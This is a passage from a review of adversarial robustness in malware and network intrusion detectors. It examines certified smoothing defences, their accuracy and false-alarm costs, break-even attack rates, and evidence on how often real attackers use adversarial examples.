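The chunk detector also did better than random deletion when Gibert and colleagues attacked both. Under a combination of several attacks, it caught 85.2% of malware, compared with 66.0% for random deletion and 33.0% for the standard model. The comparison may be unfair, however, because Gibert and colleagues give the deletion rate as 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues used 97% in their own attack tests. If 3% isn't a misprint, Gibert and colleagues tested a version of random deletion too weak to certify even one changed byte.

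### Why seeing less of the file costs accuracy

Whether a program is malicious can depend on how its parts fit together, for example on which system functions the header lists and what the code does with them. A chunk from the middle of the file doesn't show this. Malicious programs also contain harmless material, such as icons and standard library code, but every chunk of them is labeled as malware during training. Single chunks are therefore hard to classify, although voting across chunks recovers much of the lost accuracy.

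Random deletion spreads the loss of information over the whole file. At 99.5% deletion, each version of a 1 MB program keeps about 5,000 scattered bytes, and at 99.9% it keeps about 1,000. The largest possible certificate is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$ bytes, where $p$ is the deletion rate, so doubling it requires halving the share of the file that each version keeps. In the Sleipnir2 results, going from 99% to 99.5% deletion doubled the certificate and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Going from 99.5% to 99.9% made the certificate five times as large and lowered accuracy by another 12.8 points. Accuracy showed no clear pattern at lower deletion rates, perhaps because simple clues such as byte frequencies survive heavy deletion.

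A larger certificate doesn't always lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues also tried flagging a file as malware when as few as 5% of its versions were classified as malware, and retuned the underlying classifier to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. The median certificate for malware rose from 137 to 578 bytes, and the detector still missed about 7% of malware. The certificate for harmless files shrank from 137 to 10 bytes, but this matters less because few attackers want a harmless file to be flagged.

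Another option is to adjust the deletion rate to the input's length, since long inputs can lose a larger share of their contents and still be recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) did this for text in *AdaptDel* and got much larger certified regions with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but they did not test it on malware.

### Smoothing features instead of bytes

In April 2026, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, reported a certified detector with no loss of clean accuracy. It smooths the 2,381 numbers that the EMBER software calculates from a Windows program. The method works as follows:

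1. Divide the features into groups of about 50 related ones.
2. Set a random 20% of the groups to zero.
3. Add random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to 10% of the remaining features.
4. Classify the result, repeat with new random choices until there are 50 votes, and return the majority verdict.

The researchers trained a LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees, on the original files and on altered copies of the malware. They first report using 15 copies per malicious file with the settings above, but later report using five copies, with 10% of the groups removed and half as much noise. It is unclear which version produced the results.

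| Model | Standard, clean accuracy | Smoothed, clean accuracy | Standard, 40% noise | Smoothed, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 99.75% | 99.81% | 90.28% | 99.32% |
| MalConv | 98.70% | 98.33% | 65.54% | 94.76% |

The smoothed version of MalConv adds noise to the network's internal representation of the bytes. Its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points lower than the standard model's, but its mix of errors changed more. It missed 2.9% of unaltered malware, compared with 0.7% for the standard model, and raised fewer false alarms.

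In the noise tests, the smoothed models cope well with random damage, which resembles the damage in their training data. An attacker would instead choose the most harmful changes. In a more realistic test, the researchers used a program that rewrites malware without changing what it does. The standard LightGBM model still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, which left almost no room for improvement, and the smoothed model caught 99.86%. The detection rates differed noticeably only when the researchers also added random noise to the features.

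The certificate is a distance in feature space. Giri and colleagues calculate a cautious lower estimate $p_{\text{lower}}$ of the majority's true share of the vote, using a standard statistical formula called the Wilson score interval. The certified radius is then

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In their example, 90 of 100 votes give a lower estimate of about 0.78 and, with $\sigma = 0.3$, a radius of about 0.23. With 50 votes, even a unanimous result gives a radius of only about 0.3. They plot the radius for each file but report no certified accuracy, so nobody can compare the certificates with those of the earlier detectors.

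A more serious problem is that the formula applies only to smoothing that adds Gaussian noise to every feature, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains. In this detector, each feature reaches the classifier with its exact value in 72% of the versions, because 80% of the groups survive and 90% of the surviving features get no noise. A decision tree can change its answer when a feature crosses a threshold by a tiny amount, so a very small change to one feature could in theory switch 72% of the votes. The detector may be more stable than that in practice, but its paper doesn't prove it.

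Removing groups doesn't provide a proof either. Each group is missing from only 20% of the versions, so an attacker who alters one group could affect the other 80%. Random deletion obtains its certificates by hiding nearly all of the file from each vote. Giri and colleagues hide much less, which helps explain both the high clean accuracy and the lack of a guarantee.

Even a valid radius of 0.3 might offer little protection. The paper mentions no rescaling of the features, and EMBER's features include raw counts. Without rescaling, changing a count by one would move the file a distance of 1, more than three times the largest radius.

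### Attackers who change more than the certified amount

Huang and colleagues attacked their own detector, set to 97% deletion, without limiting the number of changes. The table gives the median size of each attack on Sleipnir2 and its success rate on both collections.

| Attack | Bytes changed | Sleipnir2, standard | Sleipnir2, random deletion | VTFeed, standard | VTFeed, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
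| Edits to header fields | 17 | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Edits to the old DOS header | 58 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving code to a new section | 17,200 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Filling unused space | 34,700 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| Adding sections from harmless programs | 2,100,000 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

A certificate of about 100 bytes can cover only the two header attacks, which almost never worked against the standard model. The attacks that did work changed at least a hundred times as much. Smoothing made some of them less successful and others more successful, and no certificate predicted which.

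The chunk detector's certificates scale with the size of the file, so they cover many more of the published attacks. But they no longer apply once the attacker adds as much content as the file originally had. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this limit and found that detection fell significantly beyond it. Adding harmless content is easy, and the typical 2.1 MB addition in the table is more than twice the size of the largest program in their study. An attacker has to make the file much larger to get past the certificate, which may make the file more noticeable, but the certificate can't stop an attacker willing to do that.

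*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that smoothing can make malware detectors easier to evade with large additions to a file. The researchers trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files and attacked them with changes ranging from a few bytes to several megabytes. They scored robustness from 0 to 1 by averaging the detection rate over the range of attack sizes. The BBDnn network scored 0.79 with standard training, 0.58 when smoothed with fixed-size chunks and 0.61 when smoothed with random deletion. The researchers suggest that many of the chunks or random versions contained mostly harmless material from the additions and outvoted the rest.

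This happened even though the test favoured the certified detectors. They were tested only against transfer attacks prepared on other models, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computation. But BBDnn reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so it may have left much of the added content unread. Smoothing also lowered MalConv's score from 0.18 to between 0.05 and 0.14, but usually raised the near-zero scores of two other networks. The best detector overall was an uncertified model based on EMBER features, with a robustness score of 0.80.

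### The running cost of many votes

Gibert and colleagues timed the detectors on an ordinary processor. Standard MalConv took 0.013 seconds per file, and the chunk version took 0.054 seconds. Random deletion took 0.27 seconds with 20 votes and 1.4 seconds with 100. At that rate, the 5,000 votes used for each RS-Del certificate would take more than a minute.

A graphics card speeds up the computation, but not enough for a busy mail server. Huang and colleagues needed 65 hours to certify the Sleipnir2 test set at 95% deletion, or about 17 seconds per file. The standard model took five minutes for the whole set. A server could use fewer votes for routine verdicts, but the certificates would be smaller or less certain.

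Chunk-based detectors need much less computation because each byte passes through the network only about once. In EXE-Bench, some of them were slightly faster than the standard detectors, while detectors based on random deletion or masking were the slowest.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing most of the votes with a quick check. They adjust the check using a sample of ordinary inputs so that it wrongly approves an altered input at most 5% of the time, averaged over future inputs. On ImageNet photographs, this reduced the number of model runs needed for a certificate from 1,950 to one, but the share of images with a certificate fell from 70% to 56%. Choosing the label by vote still took 50 runs.

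The method was tested on images and text but not on malware, where the weaker guarantee could be a problem. That guarantee assumes that future files, before any attack, resemble the sample used to adjust the check. Malware changes from month to month, so a security company would have to keep collecting new samples and readjusting the check. The 5% limit is also an average over all files, so the check could fail much more often on one family of malware without breaking the guarantee.

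## Network intrusion detection: small accuracy losses and many false alarms

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in traffic that is nearly all harmless, so a defence that lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point can double the number of false alarms. Several studies found that hardening these detectors barely changes their ordinary accuracy, but most didn't report the false positive rate.

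Older detectors compare traffic with signatures of known attacks. Anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything different. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) reports that signature matching raises few false alarms but misses new attacks, while anomaly detectors can catch them but raise more false alarms. Most of the detectors below instead learn from labelled examples of harmless and malicious traffic.

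### What the detector reads

Much traffic is encrypted, so these detectors usually ignore packet contents. Software groups the packets of each connection into a flow and calculates features such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, and the time between packets.

These features constrain one another. For example, the bytes per second must equal the total bytes divided by the duration, and the shortest gap between packets can't exceed the longest. The attacker also controls only one end of the connection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) counts 42 features that an attacker can influence in a dataset with 82 per flow. The others include the number of packets the victim sends back.

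*SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023), a review of realistic attacks on these detectors, illustrates the problem with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. Suppose the server closes any connection that is silent for 30 seconds. The table shows three altered flows that might all fool a detector.

| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | The attack works |
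| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | The server closes the connection, so the flow is harmless |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No such flow can exist |

Only the first is a threat. Limiting how far each feature can change doesn't rule out the other two, just as a small change to a malware detector's features may produce values that match no working program.

### Training on impossible traffic

Suppose a malicious flow has 10 packets and 10,000 bytes, so its average packet size is 1,000 bytes. PGD might lower the average to 200 without changing the other two numbers. No real flow can have this combination of values, but a detector trained on it learns to rely less on average packet size. If that feature helps separate harmless from malicious traffic, the detector will make more mistakes on ordinary flows.

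Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, generate training examples that correspond to real packets. Their method, PANTS, works as follows:

1. PGD or a similar method finds feature values that would fool the classifier.
2. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions, looks for a sequence of packets that matches the most heavily changed feature. The sequence must also obey the network's rules and the limits on the attacker.
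3. The solver adds the other features one at a time and drops any that no permitted sequence can match.
4. The developers add the resulting traffic to the training data and retrain the classifier.

Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on three related tasks: detecting VPN traffic, identifying apps and estimating video quality. In one setting, the attacker can delay a flow by up to 20% of its duration, add up to 20 packets and pad up to 20% of the existing ones.

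On app identification, standard adversarial training with PGD made the classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary traffic. Jin and Apostolaki partly blame PGD's impossible examples. However, standard adversarial training also replaces the original flows with altered ones, whereas PANTS keeps the originals. When the researchers added PGD's examples and kept the originals, robustness didn't improve but accuracy stayed high. The accuracy loss may therefore have come from removing the originals rather than from the impossible examples.

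PANTS improved robustness by about 53% on average, by the researchers' measure. It also made some classifiers less accurate, although the researchers conclude that it did not sacrifice accuracy. The standard VPN classifiers were 89.0% to 94.0% accurate and the hardened ones 86.0% to 93.8%, so the least accurate hardened classifier must have lost at least 3 percentage points. By the same reasoning, at least one app classifier lost at least 2.7 points.

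Impossible examples may be less of a problem for measuring robustness. In Zaro's experiments, altered flows broke consistency rules 74% to 93% of the time, on average across eight rules, but enforcing the rules hardly changed the results. One attack with a large budget cut a neural network's detection rate to 18.7% without the rules and 20.7% with them. However, a flow that obeys all eight rules may still be one that real packets couldn't produce, and Zaro didn't use the altered flows for training.

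### A million flows a day

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99 of them. Hardening leaves the detection rate unchanged but raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

| Daily result | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows caught | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |
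| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 5% |

Accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, but false alarms double. A detector that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

$$\frac{\pi\, t}{\pi\, t + (1-\pi)\, q},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of flows that are malicious, $t$ the detection rate and $q$ the false positive rate. Precision depends on $\pi$, so a score from a test set full of attacks doesn't carry over to a real network. If half the flows were malicious, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9% at the lower false positive rate and 99.8% at the higher one.

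### An early experiment on adversarial training

Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) believed their paper, *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, was the first to study this defence for intrusion detection. They trained a neural network to separate normal traffic from attacks using NSL-KDD, a 2009 dataset with 41 features per record. The network classified 99.61% of unaltered test records correctly. A one-step attack lowered its accuracy to 14.13%, and PGD lowered it to 8.85%.

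The researchers then mixed PGD examples into the training data, at shares from 30% to 90%. The detector became more robust, though strong attacks still reduced its accuracy considerably. Training against larger changes helped up to a point, but raising the share of altered examples made no consistent difference. Accuracy on unaltered data fell slightly, but the researchers show the drop only in a graph.

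Readers could learn little about false alarms even from an exact figure for clean accuracy. About 47% of the test records were attacks, and an accuracy of 99.61% means roughly 98 errors in 25,193 records. The false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all the errors were missed attacks, to 0.73%, if they were all false alarms. The higher rate would mean about 7,300 false alarms a day on the network in the example. The experiment also let the attacker change features, but didn't check that the changed features still described possible traffic.

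### Hardening with realistic connections

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) present a more realistic defence in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*. Their detector treats the network as a graph whose points are endpoints (each an address and port) and whose lines are the flows between them. It classifies a flow by its features and the pattern of connections around it. An attacker who controls a computer inside the network can disguise malicious flows by opening ordinary connections to other machines.

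To prepare for this, the researchers copied harmless flows and moved them to endpoints that had few connections. They left the features unchanged, so packet counts, byte totals and durations still came from real traffic. Some of the new connections may be implausible, such as a web download from a machine that runs no web server. They trained the detector first on unaltered traffic, then on a mixture with a growing number of moved flows.

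The defence worked well against some attacks. When the attacker added harmless connections, it raised the average detection rate for the Menti botnet (a network of hijacked computers) from 2.7% to 92.6%. Performance without an attack seemed unaffected. The average F1-score, which combines precision with the detection rate, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on botnet traffic and from 0.994 to 0.995 on traffic from internet-connected devices.

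Galli and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but their test data had ten harmless flows for every malicious one, so the rates follow from the precision $P$ and detection rate $R$:

$$q = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{10\,P}.$$

| Detector | F1, standard | F1, hardened | False positive rate, standard | False positive rate, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virut botnet | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.20% | 0.53% |
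| Neris botnet | 0.880 | 0.891 | 0.45% | 0.40% |
| Menti botnet | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Password attacks | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.05% | 0.13% |

Hardening more than doubled the false positive rate for Virut, but the F1-score didn't change because the detection rate also rose, from 91.3% to 94.4%. If the 100 daily attacks in the earlier example were all Virut traffic, the hardened detector would catch about three more of them and raise about 5,300 false alarms instead of 2,000. The share of alarms that are real would fall from 4.5% to 1.8%.

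Virut is the worst case, but precision fell for seven of the 13 detectors and rose for only three. The system runs a separate detector for each threat, so their false alarms add up. If no two of the five botnet detectors flagged the same harmless flow, together they would flag about 0.9% of harmless traffic before hardening and 1.3% afterwards.

### Two studies with little apparent cost

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* that hardening raised clean accuracy. They limited how far each feature could change but didn't enforce the relationships between features. Their method, LARAR, adds a penalty for neural network layers that react strongly to an attack.

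| Detector | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 28.7% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 33.2% |

The standard network had twice as many units in each layer as the LARAR network, so the gain in clean accuracy is weak evidence that hardening helps. The protection is also weak, since guessing at random between two classes would score 50%.

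The explanation for LARAR's advantage is doubtful too. The network learns a weight for each layer's penalty on reacting strongly to attacks, and both weights ended near −19. Negative weights reward strong reactions instead, so the improvement probably has another cause.

On clean data, all three detectors had a precision and detection rate of about 95%. If half the test flows were malicious, the false positive rate would be about 5%, or 50,000 false alarms a day in the example.

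*Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 95.3% accuracy on clean traffic and 94.5% under a one-step attack, which is a weak test. The hardened detector wrongly flagged about 2% of about 1.08 million harmless flows. At that rate, there would be 20,000 false alarms a day in the example.

### Removing the features that attackers can exploit

Another defence deletes the features that are easiest to manipulate. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2021), Han, Wang and colleagues (not the chest X-ray researchers) attacked their own detectors by delaying malicious packets and adding new ones. They replayed the altered traffic on a test network to confirm that the attacks still worked.

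The researchers then measured how far the attack had moved each feature towards values that would fool the detector, and retrained the detector without the most vulnerable 20%. They tested this on Kitsune, which learns normal patterns in packet sizes, counts and timing. In most cases, evasion fell by more than 50%. Adversarial training had a small and inconsistent effect, which they attribute to the attacker still being able to use the vulnerable features. They tested the defence against the same attack they had used to choose which features to remove, so other attacks might be more successful.

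Han and colleagues report that the F1-score on ordinary traffic rose or fell by no more than 5%, which they call quite small. A 5% drop could still mean many more false alarms. On one set of botnet traffic, Kitsune originally had a precision of 98% and a detection rate of 92%. If its F1-score fell by 5% while the detection rate stayed the same, precision would be about 88%, and there would be more than six times as many false alarms.

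### Detectors that resist small changes without hardening

Some detectors may not need a defence against limited changes to features. Zaro tested two standard decision-tree models, a random forest and XGBoost, against an attacker who could roughly double a typical feature's value. An exact search of every combination of permitted changes proved that the random forest would still detect at least 99.8% of the tested malicious flows, and XGBoost practically all of them. Zaro suggests that the trees rely on features the attacker can't change, such as the victim's responses, but didn't test this explanation.

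This robustness didn't extend to new types of attack. When Zaro trained the models with one type of attack left out at a time, the random forest detected an average of 76.2% of the flows of the missing type, and XGBoost detected only 40.2%.

### What a defence study should report

A study should report the detection rate and false positive rate of both the standard and the hardened detector on unaltered traffic. The researchers should set each detector's alarm threshold before the test, ideally so that both have the same false positive rate and their detection rates can be compared directly. They should also estimate the number of false alarms per day, using a realistic share of malicious traffic.

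AUROC can't replace these figures because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. An XGBoost model trained without port scans (searches for open entry points on a network) had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans but detected only 10% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Defence study | Measures of clean performance | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debicha and colleagues | Accuracy, with the loss shown only in a graph | Not reported |
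| Han and colleagues | Largest change in F1-score | Not reported for the defence |
| Jin and Apostolaki | Range of accuracy across models | Not reported |
| *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* | Accuracy, precision, detection rate and F1-score | About 2%, from the score for harmless flows |
| Galli and colleagues | Precision, detection rate and F1-score | Not reported, but can be calculated |
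| Nasir and colleagues | Accuracy, precision, detection rate and F1-score | Not reported |

The test traffic should also be newer than the traffic used to set the threshold. Zaro, who did not study defences, set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. On later traffic from the same five-day recording, the rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%. In the example, this increase alone would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day.

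## When is the lost accuracy worth accepting?

Whether a hardened model is worth its lost accuracy depends on how often attackers strike and how much harm each mistake does. For most systems nobody knows the attack rate, but a short calculation shows how high it would have to be to justify the loss.

### The break-even share of attacked inputs

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, $C$ a model's clean accuracy and $R$ its robust accuracy. Its average accuracy over all inputs is

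$$(1-p)\,C + p\,R.$$

Suppose hardening lowers $C$ by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and raises $R$ by $\Delta_{\text{robust}}$. Average accuracy then improves only if $p\,\Delta_{\text{robust}}$ is greater than $(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}$, so $p$ has to exceed

$$p^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} + \Delta_{\text{robust}}}.$$

One CIFAR-10 network has separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. Switching from the clean layers to the adversarial ones lowers clean accuracy from 94.91% to 82.77%, a loss of 12.14 points, and raises robust accuracy from 0.10% to 46.19%, a gain of 46.09 points. The adversarial layers therefore give higher average accuracy once attackers alter more than about 21% of the images. If attackers altered 10%, average accuracy would be 85.4% with the clean layers and 79.1% with the adversarial layers. At 30%, it would be 66.5% with the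 clean layers and 71.8% with the adversarial layers.

The table applies the formula to two medical models from earlier sections and to an invented defence with a much smaller clean loss.

| Model and attack | Clean loss, points | Robust gain, points | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 12.1 | 46.1 | 21% |
| Brain tumours, per patient, PGD at 8/255 | 13.3 | 73.4 | 15% |
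| Skin lesions, two classes, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 3.7 | 33.2 | 10% |
| Invented example | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |

A defence can raise accuracy on altered inputs by at most 100 points, so the accuracy it loses on clean inputs sets a minimum share of inputs that attackers must alter before it breaks even. For a defence that loses 5 points, that minimum is nearly 5%.

Nasr and colleagues trained a version of Gmail's file identifier to resist attacks that change 10 bytes of a file, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered files by 2 percentage points. Even if it had resisted every such attack, attackers would have had to alter more than 2% of all files before it made fewer mistakes overall than the original.

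Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a special case of the same calculation. They assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds and every attack on the hardened model fails. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are adversarial, the hardened model needs a clean accuracy of at least 94.05% to match it overall. These assumptions favour hardening. If hardening raised accuracy on adversarial inputs by a more realistic 50 points, the hardened model would need a clean accuracy of about 94.5%.

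### When some mistakes cost more than others

Average accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let $c_n$ be the average cost of a mistake on an unaltered input and $c_a$ the cost of a mistake on an attacked one. The break-even share becomes

$$p^* = \frac{c_n\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{c_n\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + c_a\,\Delta_{\text{robust}}}.$$

If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share for the CIFAR-10 network falls from 21% to 2.6%. If it does a hundred times as much, the share falls to 0.26%. Large ratios are plausible. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

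In medicine, $c_n$ combines two very different mistakes, missed disease and false alarms. In a hypothetical skin clinic, 2% of patients have melanoma. Hardening the clinic's model makes it miss 5 more of every 100 melanomas and raises its false positive rate by 1 percentage point. For every 1,000 patients, that means one more missed melanoma and about ten more false alarms. If a missed melanoma is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the added harm is equivalent to about 60 false alarms, with 50 of those coming from the one missed melanoma.

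Suppose also that hardening stops half of all attacks, and that each successful attack leads to unnecessary surgery, which is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even share is then about 1.2%. If a successful attack were no worse than a false alarm, the share would be about 11%. These harm ratios are invented, but the calculation shows that a clinic needs more than accuracy figures to decide whether hardening is worthwhile.

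Attackers have no reason to disguise harmless files, so the share of files that are disguised attacks can't exceed the share that are malicious. Suppose 1,000 of a million files are malicious, and hardening a detector raises its false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points and its detection rate for disguised malware by 50 points. Hardening then adds about 1,000 false alarms. If a tenth of the malware is disguised, the hardened detector catches 50 more malicious files, so it is worth using only if missing one does more harm than 20 false alarms. If only 1% is disguised, it catches 5 more, and missing one must do more harm than 200 false alarms.

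The calculation is easier when both detectors have the same false positive rate. In the Windows study that hardened a detector against MalGuise, training on new files lowered detection of ordinary malware by 0.3 points and raised detection under attack by roughly 5 points. The training would therefore be worthwhile if more than about 5% of malware used MalGuise. The same training gave no protection against PGD, so no rate of PGD attacks would justify it.

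Raff and colleagues also include the extra computation for training, which they put at 100 to over 1,000 times that of standard training. This seems too high as a general estimate. Training took about 11 times as long in the segmentation experiments of Dong and colleagues, and between 3 and 77 times as long in the MalGuise study.

### Attackers respond to the defence

The formula treats $p$ as fixed, like the share of blurred scans, but attackers decide when and whom to attack. If hardening makes them give up, the formula undervalues the defence. In the CIFAR-10 example, a hardened model that nobody attacks would keep its 82.77% accuracy. It would then be more accurate than the standard model if attackers altered more than 13% of the standard model's inputs, instead of more than 21%.

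Most of the gain disappears if attackers switch to a method that the training didn't cover. This happened to the Android detectors hardened with only half of the available code pieces once the attacker could use the other half.

The robust accuracy figures usually come from white-box attacks, which few real attackers can carry out. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. At that rate, the standard CIFAR-10 model would still classify about 63% of attacked images correctly. Even if attacks had no effect on the hardened model, its advantage on attacked images would be less than 20 points, and the break-even share would rise to about 38%. But transfer attacks can be much stronger. The one Finlayson and colleagues ran on chest X-rays reduced accuracy to 15.1%.

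A low attack rate in the past is also weak evidence about the future. Fraudsters have little reason to attack a diagnostic model that doesn't affect payments. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before they pay for some treatments, and fraudsters could then profit from a wrong answer. Attackers also concentrate on valuable cases. Finlayson and colleagues describe how a company could alter the scans in its own drug trial so that an algorithm measures smaller tumours. Such scans would be a tiny share of all medical images, but the researchers cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug within four years of approval.

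Random audits can help estimate the attack rate. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts carefully label a random sample of inputs and comparing their labels with the model's answers. Every successful attack is a mistake, so the rate of successful attacks cannot exceed the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, however, that limit is too high to rule out a costly fraud. To get a lower estimate, auditors need a way to tell attacks from ordinary errors, such as comparing each scan with the scanner's original. If they could recognise every attack and found none in 300 random inputs, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

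### How often real attacks happen

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also conducted the phishing study that NIST cites, in which the company's detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most of these samples were unlike anything in its training data. The tricks the researchers found in a small subset of the rest had been known for decades.

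This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that attackers never use optimisation, because the researchers looked only at samples the detector was uncertain about. A successful optimised attack can make a model confident in the wrong answer, as it did with the chest X-ray classifier of Finlayson and colleagues. The phishing detector might therefore have let such a page through without sending it to an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

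Attackers don't need gradients to find adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep the ones that work best and repeat. A gradient mainly shows which changes are worth trying, so searching without one takes more attempts.

The effort an attack takes also depends on human skill, which papers rarely measure. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

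In network monitoring, researchers haven't identified any intruder who used gradients to avoid detection. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still reported no such case, and described changing traffic without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also expressed doubt that the attacks in research papers would work in practice. But both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues on what real attackers do, so they add little independent evidence on that point.

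Hospitals don't yet seem to suffer from these attacks, according to Raff and colleagues. Criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, because ransomware earns more for less effort. The frauds that Finlayson and colleagues describe are hypothetical, but medical fraud is common. They cite an estimate that it cost up to $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Some clinics already choose combinations of billing codes to get higher payments, which the researchers say is arguably a form of adversarial attack.

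Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known cases of attacks on machine learning, mostly from a collection kept by MITRE, a research organisation. Several were academic demonstrations, and others were weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the companies affected. The clearest crime was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, in which the attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check and obtained $77 million. The fraud involved impersonation rather than small changes to a genuine input, so adversarial training against pixel noise might not have stopped it.

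### Should other safeguards come first?

Raff and colleagues conclude that most organisations don't need a hardened model yet. Attackers usually have an easier option. Someone who has broken into a hospital's network can edit a patient's record instead of altering a scan, and a malware author can use a packer, a common tool that disguises a program's contents. The researchers recommend cheaper safeguards, such as requiring users to register, adding handwritten rules, and retraining the model every few months so that prepared attacks stop working. Hospitals can also protect scans with digital signatures, which don't reduce the model's accuracy on unaltered scans.

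Large systems often have several safeguards already. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam detection passes activity through several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attackers who make many attempts, and the deep-learning models process only the few cases that remain. The system also delays its response, so spammers struggle to learn which change worked. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) likewise object that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

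However, blocking easier attacks makes adversarial examples more attractive. Finlayson and colleagues note that X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a clinic that submits another patient's scan. An adversarial example would pass this check because it keeps the patient's identifying features. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option for attackers, and advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

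Waiting until the first attack to add defenses is risky for hospitals because their software is hard to update. According to Finlayson and colleagues, most US hospitals in 2013 were still using disease codes published in 1978, even though the replacement had appeared in 1990. A hospital that buys an unprotected model may be unable to replace it for years.

Raff and colleagues recommend hardening for governments, banks and companies whose models many customers build on. The case for hardening is also strong when attackers can study the product. Antivirus companies sell their detectors to home users, so an attacker can buy a copy and take it apart. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies for Cylance's detector.

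### Who bears the lost accuracy in medicine?

Finlayson and colleagues call the choice between robustness and accurate diagnosis an ethical conundrum, and ask designers to measure the trade-off and state it openly. Dong and colleagues put more weight on robustness, because an attack could harm patients and damage public trust in medical AI. Raff and colleagues recommend that most organisations maximise ordinary accuracy first.

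Mistakes caused by a defence and mistakes caused by an attack can harm different people, so counting them doesn't settle this dispute. The accuracy lost on ordinary images harms patients whom nobody is attacking, as with the extra wrong diagnoses in the brain tumour study, and the hospital knows about this loss in advance. In many of the frauds that Finlayson and colleagues imagine, the insurer loses money. It is hard to justify giving patients worse diagnoses to protect an insurer's budget.

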